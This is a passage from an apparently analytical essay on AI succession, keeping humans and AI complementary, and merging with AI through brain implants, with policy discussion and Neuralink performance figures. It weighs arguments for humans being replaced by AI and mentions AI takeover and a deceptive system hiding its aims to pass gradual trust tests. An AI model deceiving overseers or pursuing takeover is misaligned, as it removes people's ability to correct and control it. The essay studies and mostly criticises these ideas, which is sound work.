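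The moral argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that machines would matter to the claim that humans should go. *Alignment and succession* compares successionists to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener than real ones. Another commenter finds this unfair, because a better forest would not be plastic. It might have the giant chestnuts that American forests have lost, and no ticks. Similarly, someone who had known a wise and compassionate AI for years might sincerely prefer it as a descendant to any child. But the commenter would still not replace every forest on Earth with the improved kind, because variety has value too. This reasoning supports adding AI minds to the world but not removing human ones.

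Machines would need to remove humans only if both wanted the same resources, and even then the machines would lose very little by sharing. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine civilisation spread across the solar system could leave the planet to humans and give up almost nothing. A strict maximiser would still want that last two-billionth. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks in *Superhuman Moral Standing* whether some beings could matter more than humans do. If they could, the maximiser's claim would be stronger. But if a theory requires eight billion people to die for so small a gain, most people will reasonably conclude that something is wrong with the theory.

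Page's charge of speciesism fails for a related reason. A speciesist gives a machine's pain less weight than an equal human pain. Musk could weigh the two equally and still object to AI killing everyone, just as a person can object to being murdered by somebody whose life is going better. *Alignment and succession* goes further and holds that people may defend their place in the world without proving they deserve it. One commenter replies that AI companies, or the AI systems themselves, could claim the same right. If everyone defends their own, the strongest will win, and that may not be humans. A rule against killing or displacing existing people to make room for better ones would protect humans more reliably, since it could also protect older AI systems from newer ones.

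### If competition makes succession unavoidable

Sutton gives Patel a predictive argument in four steps: humanity has no common government or consensus about how to run the world; researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans augmented with AI. This forecast is weaker than it first appears because it includes augmented humans, so a world of merged people and machines would confirm it.

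Progress in AI supports Sutton's expectation that researchers will build AI that goes beyond the human level. It gives less support to his claim that they will understand what they have made. Engineers train today's systems instead of designing them part by part, and they cannot fully explain the results. This undermines one of his reasons for pride, that people would understand the minds they design in a way they do not understand their children.

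It is also uncertain whether greater intelligence would give AI power. Humans dominate chimpanzees, but the cleverest humans seldom rule the rest. A brilliant system that depends on people for electricity and permission to act has only as much power as they let it have. They may well let it have more and more, for the competitive reasons that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Restraint is difficult without a world government. Rival states did agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but those were far easier to give up than AI would be.

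Even if the forecast is right, it does not show that the outcome would be good. Sutton tells Patel that some successions would be good and others bad, although in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* he calls the creation of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good". Patel replies that a Russian in the 1900s who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it. In *Handing over humanity*, an employee of a large AI company told Teslo (2026) that he could see no future except permanent human disempowerment, ideally under a benevolent AI, but that this was not the outcome he preferred.

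Supporters of e/acc tend to conflate predicting an outcome with judging it good. According to a critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, when they are told that natural tendencies are not automatically good, they reply that fighting the universe is pointless. That only repeats the forecast. A forest fire also releases energy very efficiently, but that doesn't give people a duty to spread it. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* offers a better defence, saying that Verdon does not expect AI to kill everyone, because he thinks a world with less consciousness would have less value. But that would mean Verdon judges outcomes by the consciousness in them, so the thermodynamics adds nothing to the case.

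If the predictive argument is right, a worthy successor is also less likely. If competition decides which machines succeed us, the winners will be those best at gaining power, and they will be conscious or kind only if that helps them win. To get a better successor, developers would have to hold back powerful but unworthy systems. The first step of Sutton's argument suggests that nobody could organise this, and if somebody could, succession would not be inevitable.

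Sutton adds that change should be voluntary. Taken strictly, this would rule out removing humanity as long as anyone refused. Torres, a critic of these movements, says in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that practically everybody would refuse. Torres cites no survey, but the claim is probably close to the truth about extinction. It is less clearly true of handing over control, because people can agree to each small step without agreeing to the result.

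### An heir in case of disaster

There is a precautionary argument for AI successors that could appeal even to people who would never choose to be replaced. A virus that killed every human would not infect computers. If a pandemic or a war ended humanity, AI could keep human knowledge in use, and if the machines were conscious, there would still be someone to enjoy it. Musk reasoned similarly when, as Roytburg reports, he told the court that SpaceX was "life insurance for life as we know it", though his survivors would presumably include people on other planets.

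An AI heir would have to survive the disaster and then run without human help. A nuclear war would destroy power stations and chip factories as well as people, and AI might itself have caused the catastrophe. Where the argument works, it supports building AI that can outlast humans, but it does not require humans to give up anything while they are alive. The seed vault on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago, similarly protects the world's crops without replacing any farms. For people who value humanity itself, the best heir would stay in reserve and try to bring humans back, which is far beyond present technology. Any such heir would also be dangerous, because machines that could manage without people would have less reason to keep them alive.

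### How much would be lost?

If AI survived human extinction, the long-run future could lose all, some or none of its value, depending on what makes it valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of human extinction this century is 10%, with 8 percentage points from an AI takeover that the AI survives and 2 from a war or pandemic that leaves neither people nor AI. The deaths of everyone alive would be terrible on almost any theory, so the table leaves them out and counts only the value of the long-run future.

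| What gives the future its value | Share lost if humans die and AI survives | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Human lives | All | 10% |
| Human lives and accumulated knowledge, equally | Half | 6% |
| Good experiences, which AI would certainly have | None | 2% |
| Good experiences, which AI has a one-in-four chance of having | Three-quarters, on average | 8% |

The highest estimate is five times the lowest, though the events are the same. Someone who accepts the whole moral argument but doubts that the machines would be conscious and live well arrives at 8%, close to the estimate of someone who cares only about humans. The doubt about consciousness affects the estimate more than the theory of value does. If the machines might suffer, the figure could rise above 10%, because a universe full of misery is worse than an empty one. The top row also depends on who counts as human. Torres objects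 in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the label hides people who reject AI heirs but still want radically altered descendants to replace the present species.

The same figures can help judge the value of a self-sufficient AI as a backup. Suppose it would survive half of the wars and pandemics that would otherwise leave nothing. For the person in the bottom row, that saves a quarter of one percentage point, so making AI self-sufficient would do more harm than good if it also raised the chance of a takeover by more than a third of a point. For someone who values only human lives, the backup saves nothing unless it can restore them.

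In most disputes about AI and extinction, both sides think extinction would be bad. The two sides of the succession dispute may not agree on that, which makes it more like the dispute over AI companions that Koçak and colleagues also examined. In that dispute, Andrew Huberman accepts Eugenia Kuyda's evidence that companions reduce loneliness, but questions whether comfort from a machine is the good that people wanted.

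Handing over control raises the same difficulty even if nobody dies. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI should make most high-stakes decisions once it is aligned, coherent and well tested, and that its values should change as it reflects. Those values may move away from the ones people tested. If humans could not then take the decisions back, a person who prizes self-government would count the handover as a catastrophe, while a person who cares only about well-being might count it as a success.

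Some people would also count a permanent ban on superintelligent AI as a catastrophe, because it could keep civilisation from ever reaching maturity in Bostrom's sense. If such a ban had an 8% chance, a confident successionist would add it to the 2% chance of a war or pandemic that left nothing, and report a total risk of 10%. The person who values only human lives would report the same total, but the two estimates share only the 2% for war or pandemic.

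## The case for keeping humans and AI complementary

The case for succession assumes that people will eventually have little to add to what machines can do. Supporters of complementarity doubt this or want to prevent it. Some forecast that human work will stay valuable as AI improves. Others think this depends on the kinds of AI that engineers choose to build, and still others want governments to ban AI that could replace people altogether.

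Keeping humans and AI complementary could reduce the risk of catastrophe for several reasons. People who do necessary work can refuse to do it, which gives them a veto. When many people have scarce skills, no small group holds all the power. And when institutions change slowly, people have time to notice a mistake before it becomes permanent. These protections don't always come together. For example, a hospital could pay its doctors well but give them no say over its software.

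### Forecasts that people will stay useful

In *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?*, a 2024 post on the blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith complained that both AI's makers and its critics treat it as a "human remover". He compared AI with electricity. Edison built generating stations in 1881, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric one saved no money. The gains came in the 1920s, after engineers gave each workbench its own small motor and rearranged the factory around a production line. The new factories needed people to run the machine tools, check quality and plan production. Smith thought companies that tried to replace a worker with a language model were making the same mistake as the owners who only replaced the engine.

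The labour economist David Autor studies why some of this new work pays well. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) compare two American jobs that involve preventing collisions. School crossing guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000. Almost anyone can learn to guard a crossing within three days, while a controller needs years of training. Expertise is therefore well paid only while it is both necessary and scarce. Technology can destroy the value of expertise, as translation software is doing to translators' skills, but it can also make new expertise valuable. Hardly anyone had heard of a "data scientist" before 2008, but by 2024 the United States had 246,000 of them, with median earnings of $113,000. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

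Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to work better as a collaborator than as a replacement in most expert jobs, because it is unreliable. Software that acts alone has to be right nearly every time, but an expert can reject bad advice, so software that only advises can make many mistakes and still be useful. This explains well why companies have kept their experts so far, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to do so for the next fifty years, because the argument reverses if the software becomes more reliable than the expert. The three economists think AGI is a distant goal, and much of their forecast depends on that.

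The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a bolder forecast, since they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Somebody has to turn a new method into a product, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, they also have to find out whether it works. Epic, for example, sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

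Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge because they think AI alone will rarely do much better than people who use AI, though they concede that chess is an exception. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it, much as factory workers now program and monitor machines. They prefer audits, alarms that summon a person when a system behaves oddly, automatic cut-offs, and designs that let people undo what a system has done to having a person approve every action. They think someone with that job would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor.

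Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that slow adoption protects against misaligned AI. A system has to do well at minor decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, so one that misread its instructions would fail early. But a system that was hiding its aims would pass those tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and they expect better AI to help detect it too. If they are wrong, slow adoption might only delay a takeover.

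So far the labour market has fitted their forecast better than it has fitted predictions of mass unemployment. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that US unemployment was still below 5% and that employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. The heads of AI companies have softened their warnings too. Newport's *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse. But *AI is not normal technology* points out that effects may be gradual only at first, and that slow and fast scenarios would look much the same in their early years.

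Smith has become far gloomier. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (February 2026), he wrote that AI agents were taking over much of software engineering. Human engineers still checked the code, but he expected their checks to become uneconomical as the agents improved. If he is right, companies could also automate supervision, the work Narayanan and Kapoor expect to grow.

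### Designing AI that needs people

If human work won't stay valuable by default, engineers might keep it valuable by building machines that extend what people can do instead of imitating them. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made this case in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, which encouraged researchers to treat imitation as the goal. Brynjolfsson imagined that Daedalus, an inventor in Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no modern medicine, because the machines would only have done work that people already did.

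In Brynjolfsson's trap, workers lose bargaining power as machines imitate them, and without it they cannot demand a share of the wealth or a different kind of technology. They keep that power if machines make them more capable instead. Brynjolfsson thought engineers, managers and lawmakers all had too much incentive to automate. Kulveit and colleagues later extended the worry about lost power from workers to citizens.

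Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. An "automator" shows anyone, trained or not, which part to fix, which makes the mechanics' training worthless. An "assistant" suggests tests and repairs to trained mechanics, who can then take on harder problems. It helps most of them, but it may hurt experienced mechanics by letting novices compete with them. A training tool teaches aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, and it takes nobody's work because hardly anybody yet knows how to do this. For that reason, the economists count only technologies that create new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker.

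The difference matters for safety as well as wages. An airline that used the automator would still have a human beside every aircraft, but that person would not know enough to recognise a dangerous instruction, so their power to veto one would be of little use.

The economist Joshua Gans finds the idea of pro-worker AI too vague. In *WTF is pro-worker AI?*, he says he still doesn't know what the term means after reading the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues that introduces it. Some of that paper's examples support his criticism. Acemoglu and colleagues approve of an app that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results by camera, but disapprove of Amazon Flex, which hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers by phone. Yet they guess that the technology is much the same and that the difference lies in what the employer wants. A distinction based on employers' intentions would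 be hard to write into a tax code.

Even a clear definition wouldn't explain why companies don't already build such tools, if they are so productive. This is partly because automation can benefit shareholders even when it lowers output. Suppose a product earns $100 million, with $40 million going to workers with rare knowledge and the rest to shareholders. An automated version earns only $90 million, but the workers get just $15 million of it. Shareholders gain $15 million even though the total falls. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. They also blame the AI industry's business models and its fixation on AGI.

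Smith doubts that society can steer AI this way. In *AI's big messaging pivot*, he argues that nobody can dictate the economic value of a technology before it exists. But he thinks researchers might change direction themselves by aiming to give people new powers instead of copying what people already do.

### A program that looks where scientists don't

*Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery* (Sourati and Evans, 2022) describes a working program that complements scientists by suggesting plausible ideas they are unlikely to have by themselves. A discovery by the information scientist Don Swanson inspired it. One group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, to thick blood, and another showed that fish oil makes blood thinner. Nobody had connected the two findings because nobody knew both sets of papers. Swanson proposed fish oil as a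 treatment, and later experiments supported the idea.

The program starts with a property, such as the ability to treat asthma, and a set of drugs that no paper has yet linked to it. It scores each drug's plausibility from the wording of past papers. A standard technique called word2vec turns every word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The more closely a drug's list resembles the one for "asthma", the higher the drug's score.

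The program also gives each drug a distance score based on who wrote the papers. It builds a network in which every paper joins its authors to the drugs and diseases it mentions, then counts the steps on the shortest path from the drug to asthma. A short path means some scientist, or a close colleague, already knows about both, while the connection is unlikely to occur to anyone if the path is long.

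Because the two scores use different units, the program ranks the drugs on each and converts the ranks to positions on a bell curve. It then combines them:

score = β × distance + (1 − |β|) × plausibility

The researcher sets β between −1 and 1. At 0, the program ranks ideas by plausibility alone. With a negative β it favours ideas close to what scientists already know, and so predicts what they will find next, while with a positive β it favours ideas far from what they know. Suppose drug A scores −1 for distance and 2 for plausibility, while drug B scores 1.5 and 1.2. At β = 0, A scores higher overall, at 2 to B's 1.2. At β = 0.3, B scores higher, at 1.29 to A's 1.1. At β = 1, the program ignores plausibility and may suggest nonsense.

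To test the method, Sourati and Evans gave the program only papers from before 2001, or before 2020 for Covid-19, and compared its suggestions with what scientists did afterwards. They used about 1.5 million papers on inorganic materials to study three energy-related properties, and a medical database of more than 28 million papers to study some 400 diseases. As β rose, fewer of the suggestions matched later discoveries. For the energy properties and 70% of the diseases other than Covid-19, scientists also took longer to make the discoveries that did match. None of the Covid-19 drugs that the program chose when β was positive had entered a registered trial by August 2021.

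To test whether scientists had ignored these suggestions because they were bad, Sourati and Evans checked them against physical calculations or data on how proteins interact, which were available for 178 of the 404 properties. The share of suggestions that scientists later discovered fell steeply as β passed zero, but the suggestions' average quality did not collapse until β reached nearly 0.4. The best balance usually lay between 0.2 and 0.3. For thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity, quality rose sharply as the program moved away from where most scientists were working.

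These quality scores come from models rather than laboratories, and Sourati and Evans counted a Covid-19 drug as a discovery once it entered a trial, whether or not it worked. Still, the results are good evidence that engineers can build AI to fill gaps in human knowledge. This adds diversity, because people and machines that search in different places are less likely to overlook the same thing. But it doesn't make the scientists irreplaceable, because the same program imitates them when β is negative, and a laboratory could run it at both settings to cover the familiar ground as well. The 2022 program depended on people to write the papers and test the ideas, but nothing in its design ensured that it would always depend on them.

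### A limit on what AI may be

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would not leave the matter to designers. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) defines AGI as the combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth) and intelligence (skill at mental tasks). He argues that people are so effective because they have all three, and that only a machine with all three could replace them entirely.

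A hospital could use AI with one or two of these three properties and still need its staff. One program might read scans better than any radiologist but be unable to do anything else. An assistant might answer any medical question well but act only when a doctor asked it to. A delivery robot could find its own way around the wards but couldn't treat patients. A system with high levels of all three properties could do any job there that didn't require manual work, and could direct robots to do the manual work.

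Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from building such systems and to encourage "Tool AI", which people can control however capable it becomes. He thinks Tool AI could provide most of what people want from AI, including new medicines and faster science. People might still build more independent systems later, once they knew how to do so safely. The limit could therefore be temporary, unlike the permanent ban that some successionists would count as a catastrophe. But it could last a very long time if lifting it required worldwide agreement.

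It would also be difficult to enforce. A programmer can turn a general assistant into an agent with a short piece of code that feeds its answers back to it as new instructions. Aguirre himself expects people to combine tools into larger systems, and such a system could have all three properties even if none of its parts did. When he wrote in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, and companies were working hard to add it. By February 2026, agents were doing much of the work that Smith described, so governments would have to restrict products that many businesses already use.

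### Taxes, liability and limits

The mildest policies change what it costs to employ people. Acemoglu and colleagues say that the US taxes hiring much more heavily than investment in software. Suppose a firm pays 25% tax on wages and 5% on software. A worker paid $100,000 costs it $125,000, while software priced at $110,000 costs $115,500, so the firm buys the software. If both rates were 15%, the worker would be cheaper, at $115,000 against $126,500. Equal taxes would save jobs only where the worker and the software cost similar amounts. If the software's price fell to $10,000, the firm would buy it under either system.

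Governments can also use their power as customers. Public insurance pays for 43% of American health care, and Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that it could reimburse nurses who use AI to provide care that once required a doctor. As a precedent, they point to electronic health records, which spread from about 10% of US hospitals to nearly all in less than a decade after Congress introduced incentives and penalties in 2009. They also propose giving workers more say over AI in the workplace and some ownership of their expertise, so that an employer could not freely use recordings of their work to train their replacement.

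Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would pay for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. Suppose an unsupervised hospital system has a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs $500 million, and supervisors who cost $2 million a year would prevent half of those accidents. If patients bear the losses, the developer saves $2 million a year by leaving out the supervisors. If the developer bears them, supervision lowers its expected yearly cost from $5 million in damages to $4.5 million in damages and wages.

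Liability works only if there are survivors to sue and the developer can afford to pay. For the worst risks, Aguirre wants hard caps on the computing power companies may use to train and run AI. Few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could track them and require built-in limits. Developers would also have to prove that the most capable systems were safe before developing or releasing them. Smith favours some limits on data centres for an economic reason. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better, but this holds only while AI cannot take the land and energy people need.

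Kapoor and Narayanan oppose strict controls on who may have powerful AI. The main techniques for building AI are well known and rivals catch up within months, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could make the controls ineffective. They also fear that governments would decide what researchers could publish. They would rather spend money on resilience, for instance by testing the computer security of hospitals and power grids and by screening orders for synthetic biology.

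This dispute shows a conflict within the case for complementarity. A cap on computing power would protect the human veto over AI but give great power to whoever enforced it. Spreading AI widely would disperse power, but it would make it easier for someone to build the system Aguirre fears.

### Would those who drop the human win?

One objection to all these policies is that firms and states that keep people in charge will lose to more efficient rivals that don't. This objection is based on the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

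Firms sometimes replace workers for reasons that have little to do with efficiency, such as saving tax or weakening their workers' bargaining position. Better laws can stop this without making anybody less competitive. This part of the reply is sound, but it doesn't apply where machines do the work better.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that regulators have stopped races to the bottom before. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore the cost. The races ended when the law made the companies bear it themselves. They see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

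This is good evidence that careful companies can beat reckless ones, but it does little to show that companies with people in charge can beat those without, because the winner's cars have no drivers. Safety rules and liability favour human involvement only while it makes a service safer. If machines became safer on their own, the same rules and liability would give companies a reason to remove people.

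Regulators have also done best where harm is easy to see and trace. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. Companies copied one another's recommendation algorithms, regulators were slow, and researchers still disagree about how much damage the algorithms did. A gradual loss of human influence would probably be more like social media than a car crash, because no single company would have caused it and victims couldn't easily prove it.

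Consumer demand might protect human jobs without any law. The economist Alex Imas, whom Smith quotes, expects lasting demand for work in which the human element is the product, such as nursing, teaching, live performance and personal cooking. Smith is sceptical because he has seen people pay extra for a Waymo to avoid talking to a driver. Even if Imas is right, this demand would do more to protect people's incomes than their control over society, since they could earn a good living as chefs or musicians while machines ran the banks, the army and the power grid.

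The objection is hardest to answer for states. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that is careless with civilian AI mostly harms its own people, so it has no reason to race. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. But their analysis excludes military AI, where rivals have the most reason to fear being slower.

On military rivalry, Aguirre argues that AGI would take power from whichever state built it, so racing makes no sense and every state has a selfish reason to agree to limits. This would persuade only governments that expected to lose control of their own AGI. A government that trusted its engineers might still see a decisive advantage in going first, and the others would want proof that it was keeping to the agreement. Inspectors could provide that proof by counting specialised chips for as long as advanced AI needs large numbers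 of them, but they would have far less to count if more efficient methods made those chips unnecessary.

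## The case for merging with AI, and the objections

Advocates of merging with AI doubt that agreements to limit it will last. They expect someone to build machines that can outthink people, and they would rather people merge with those machines than compete against them or be replaced by them.

### One team instead of two

Sam Altman's 2017 blog post *The Merge* gives the argument in its simplest form. Altman argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. People could serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or they could work out what a successful merger looks like. He thought a merger was probably the best case because it would put everyone on one team whose members cared about each other.

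He used the word loosely, for anything from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot, and he believed the merger had already begun. He said that phones directed what people did, that social media feeds determined how they felt, and that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. These examples fit poorly with a hopeful view, because the machine affects the person much more than the person affects the machine. Kulveit and colleagues could use every one of them to illustrate gradual disempowerment. Closeness would also not be enough to prevent conflict. Two parties stop fighting when they have the same goals or agree to share, and an implant would not automatically give a person the AI's goals.

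Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to make brain implants. The next year he argued that people would have to connect their brains to technology or end up useless, "like a pet", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*. In a 2018 Axios interview, *Elon Musk*, he pointed out that humans had pushed other primates into small habitats and zoos after becoming much cleverer than them. He wanted a "symbiosis" with AI that would also stop governments and large corporations from monopolising intelligence.

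Musk thinks the main obstacle is slow communication. He estimates that the average person's output is less than one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody says or types that many words. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he compares this with an AI that could exchange trillions of bits per second. He says talking to a human would be "like talking to a tree" for the AI, and that even a kindly one would get bored waiting for a person to finish a sentence.

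Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain network Ethereum, made a more political case in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argues that unless a world government can find every small group experimenting with AI on laptops, somebody will eventually create a superintelligence that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and that no number of humans using tools with their hands could compete with it. He would therefore start with brain-computer interfaces, which could cut the delay between person and computer from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain might come next, followed by uploading minds to computers.

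In 2024, Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8% or 9%. He also took seriously the fear that people would respond to this risk by giving all power to one organisation, creating a totalitarian government that nobody could escape. Merging with AI is attractive if it could avoid both dangers.

But Buterin's premise implies that an implant would not be enough. If people who type fall behind an AI that is a thousand times faster, people with implants should fall behind too, because their brains would still be slow. An implant might save the ten seconds it takes to type a question, but the person would still need a minute to think about the answer. That is presumably why Buterin's plan ends with uploading.

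### What a brain link would be for

niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, went looking for a clear explanation of how merging with AI would work and could not find one. Building on earlier work, the essay separates three purposes that people often run together: enhancing humans, joining them to an AI, and using brain data to align an AI.

Fifty years from now, a radiologist enhanced with an implant might recall every scan she had ever seen. The implant would improve her thinking as writing and computers have improved everyone's, and it would not need to contain any AI. If the hospital joined her to an AI instead, her thinking would become a working part of the system. She might do the long-term planning, where a misaligned system could do the most harm, while the software handled the short steps. Or she might be able to override the system's decisions.

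If the hospital used her brain to align the AI, the software would describe possible outcomes and the implant would measure how much she liked each one. The software would then look for ways to bring about the ones she liked best. This assumes that the brain contains a readable record of what a person ultimately wants. niplav doubts this, because brains don't seem to keep final goals separate from habits and from the means to those goals. For example, a slice of cake may produce a strong signal in someone who sincerely wants to lose weight.

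Whole brain emulation goes much further. It would need a scan fine enough to record the brain's connections, a model of how each kind of neuron behaves, and a computer powerful enough to simulate all the neurons together. In 2024 a research consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring map also does not show how the connections change as the brain learns.

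If emulation worked, it would solve the problem of speed. An emulated researcher running a thousand times faster than a living one would do a year's work in under nine hours. niplav sees this as a possible way to make AI safe, because emulated people would keep most of their human values and could work on alignment before dangerous systems arrived. Better brain implants might help develop emulation by giving neuroscientists more data from living brains. The plan fails if dangerous AI arrives before emulation does, and AI is advancing much faster than brain scanning.

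### What implants can do in late 2026

Neuralink's device is about the size of a US quarter. It has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*, and a surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When the user tries to move a hand, the electrodes detect nearby neurons firing, and software turns the pattern into cursor movement.

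Many of the electrodes may produce nothing useful. Musk said on the Lex Fridman podcast that only 10–15% were working in Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient, and that about 400 provided signals in the second. Signals also drift, so users have had to retrain the software for about ten minutes a day. Neuralink used more than 50,000 hours of recordings to train a model that is less affected by drift, and some users now need only ten minutes a week, according to CHIP's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026).

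By November 2026 about 26people were using Neuralink's implant, up from seven about a year earlier, all with severe disabilities. Its rival Synchron, which avoids opening the skull by placing its device in a blood vessel, had reached 15 people. Forlini found no brain implant on the American market yet, though one industry executive thought regulators might clear the first within three or four years.

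Engineers measure the cursor's performance in bits per second. Choosing one of 1,024 equally likely squares conveys 10 bits, so a user who clicks the right square every second scores 10, and mistakes lower the score. Neuralink's record, which CHIP attributes to a participant known as P15, is 11.32. The company's figure for an able-bodied person with a mouse is 8 to 10, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). In 2017 the best of three participants in a Stanford University study managed 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. CHIP warns that laboratories use different tasks and formulas, so these comparisons are rough.

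Implants for speech and typing have improved too. One Neuralink participant produced 75 words a minute in the first week, with errors in 5.8% of them, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type* describes a man with a spinal cord injury who typed 110 characters a minute by attempting to move his fingers, in trials by BrainGate, an academic consortium. Another BrainGate participant used a speech implant at home for nearly two years with over 99% of words correct, according to Paradromics' *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability*.

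Conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, because a reader can often guess what comes next. At five letters a word, conversation therefore conveys about 12.5 bits per second, and Neuralink's speech implant about half that. The best implants have thus brought paralysed people close to what others do with a mouse or a voice. Arbaugh, who previously worked a screen with a stick held in his mouth, now controls a cursor with his implant, although Vance's LIFE magazine profile of him, *The Merge*, describes AI fused into his brain.

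Higher rates may be possible. Paradromics, another implant company, measured more than 200 bits per second in preclinical tests. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026) compare this with about 10 bits per second for electrodes on the brain's surface and about 1 for devices in blood vessels (*Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*). Their benchmark measures how much information the device can carry, which may be more than a person could deliberately send.

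| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Device in a blood vessel | about 1 |
| Able-bodied person with a mouse | 8–10 |
| Neuralink's cursor record | 11.32 |
| Conversation, at one bit per letter | about 12.5 |
| Paradromics' preclinical tests | over 200 |
| Musk's forecast for about 2029 | 1 million |
| Memory of one Nvidia H100 chip | about 27 trillion |

The H100, an AI chip from 2022, moves data between its memory and its processor more than two trillion times faster than P15 moved information to a cursor. A link that met Musk's forecast would still be 27 million times slower than the chip.

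There is also little sign that the forecast will come true. In 2024 Musk told the podcast that links might reach a million bits per second in five years, and that he hoped for ten participants by the end of that year. Neuralink ended the year with three. The cursor rate roughly tripled between 2017 and 2026, and at that pace it would take about another ninety years to reach a million bits per second. New kinds of electrodes could speed up progress, as the preclinical results suggest. In October 2026 Musk still promised that output would far exceed the fastest speech or typing within a few years, as El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports.

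Investors are also funding other approaches. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, raised $252 million in January 2026 from investors including OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. The company wants to use ultrasound, which could reach more neurons than electrodes do, without implants in brain tissue. Financiarul's *OpenAI investește în Merge Labs, startup co-fondat de Sam Altman* explains that ultrasound would detect neural activity through changes in blood flow. Blood flow takes seconds to respond, while a neuron fires in about a millisecond. Ultrasound might therefore show activity across much more of the brain but be too slow for rapid communication, unless the molecules that Merge Labs hopes to attach to neurons provide a faster signal.

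The brain itself may be the tighter limit. Paradromics discusses an estimate by Zheng and Meister that people's deliberate behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second. If that is right, most of the delay comes from thinking and choosing, and a device that bypasses the hands cannot remove it. Sending more information into the brain would not help much either, because the senses already take in gigabits per second.

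The company objects that the body must handle more than this, because describing the positions of 14 groups of joints, with ten possible positions each, ten times a second, takes about 465 bits per second. But that calculation treats each position as independent of the one before. Bodies move smoothly, so the true figure is lower. People also don't consciously choose most of these positions.

Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, expects future devices to read the brain "cognitively upstream from language". He told Forlini that a device might work out what somebody was hungry for before they knew it, and order the food. This could get more information out of a brain than speech does, but the person would decide less, because the software would be acting on signals they had not yet turned into a choice.

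### Would the human part slow the machine down?

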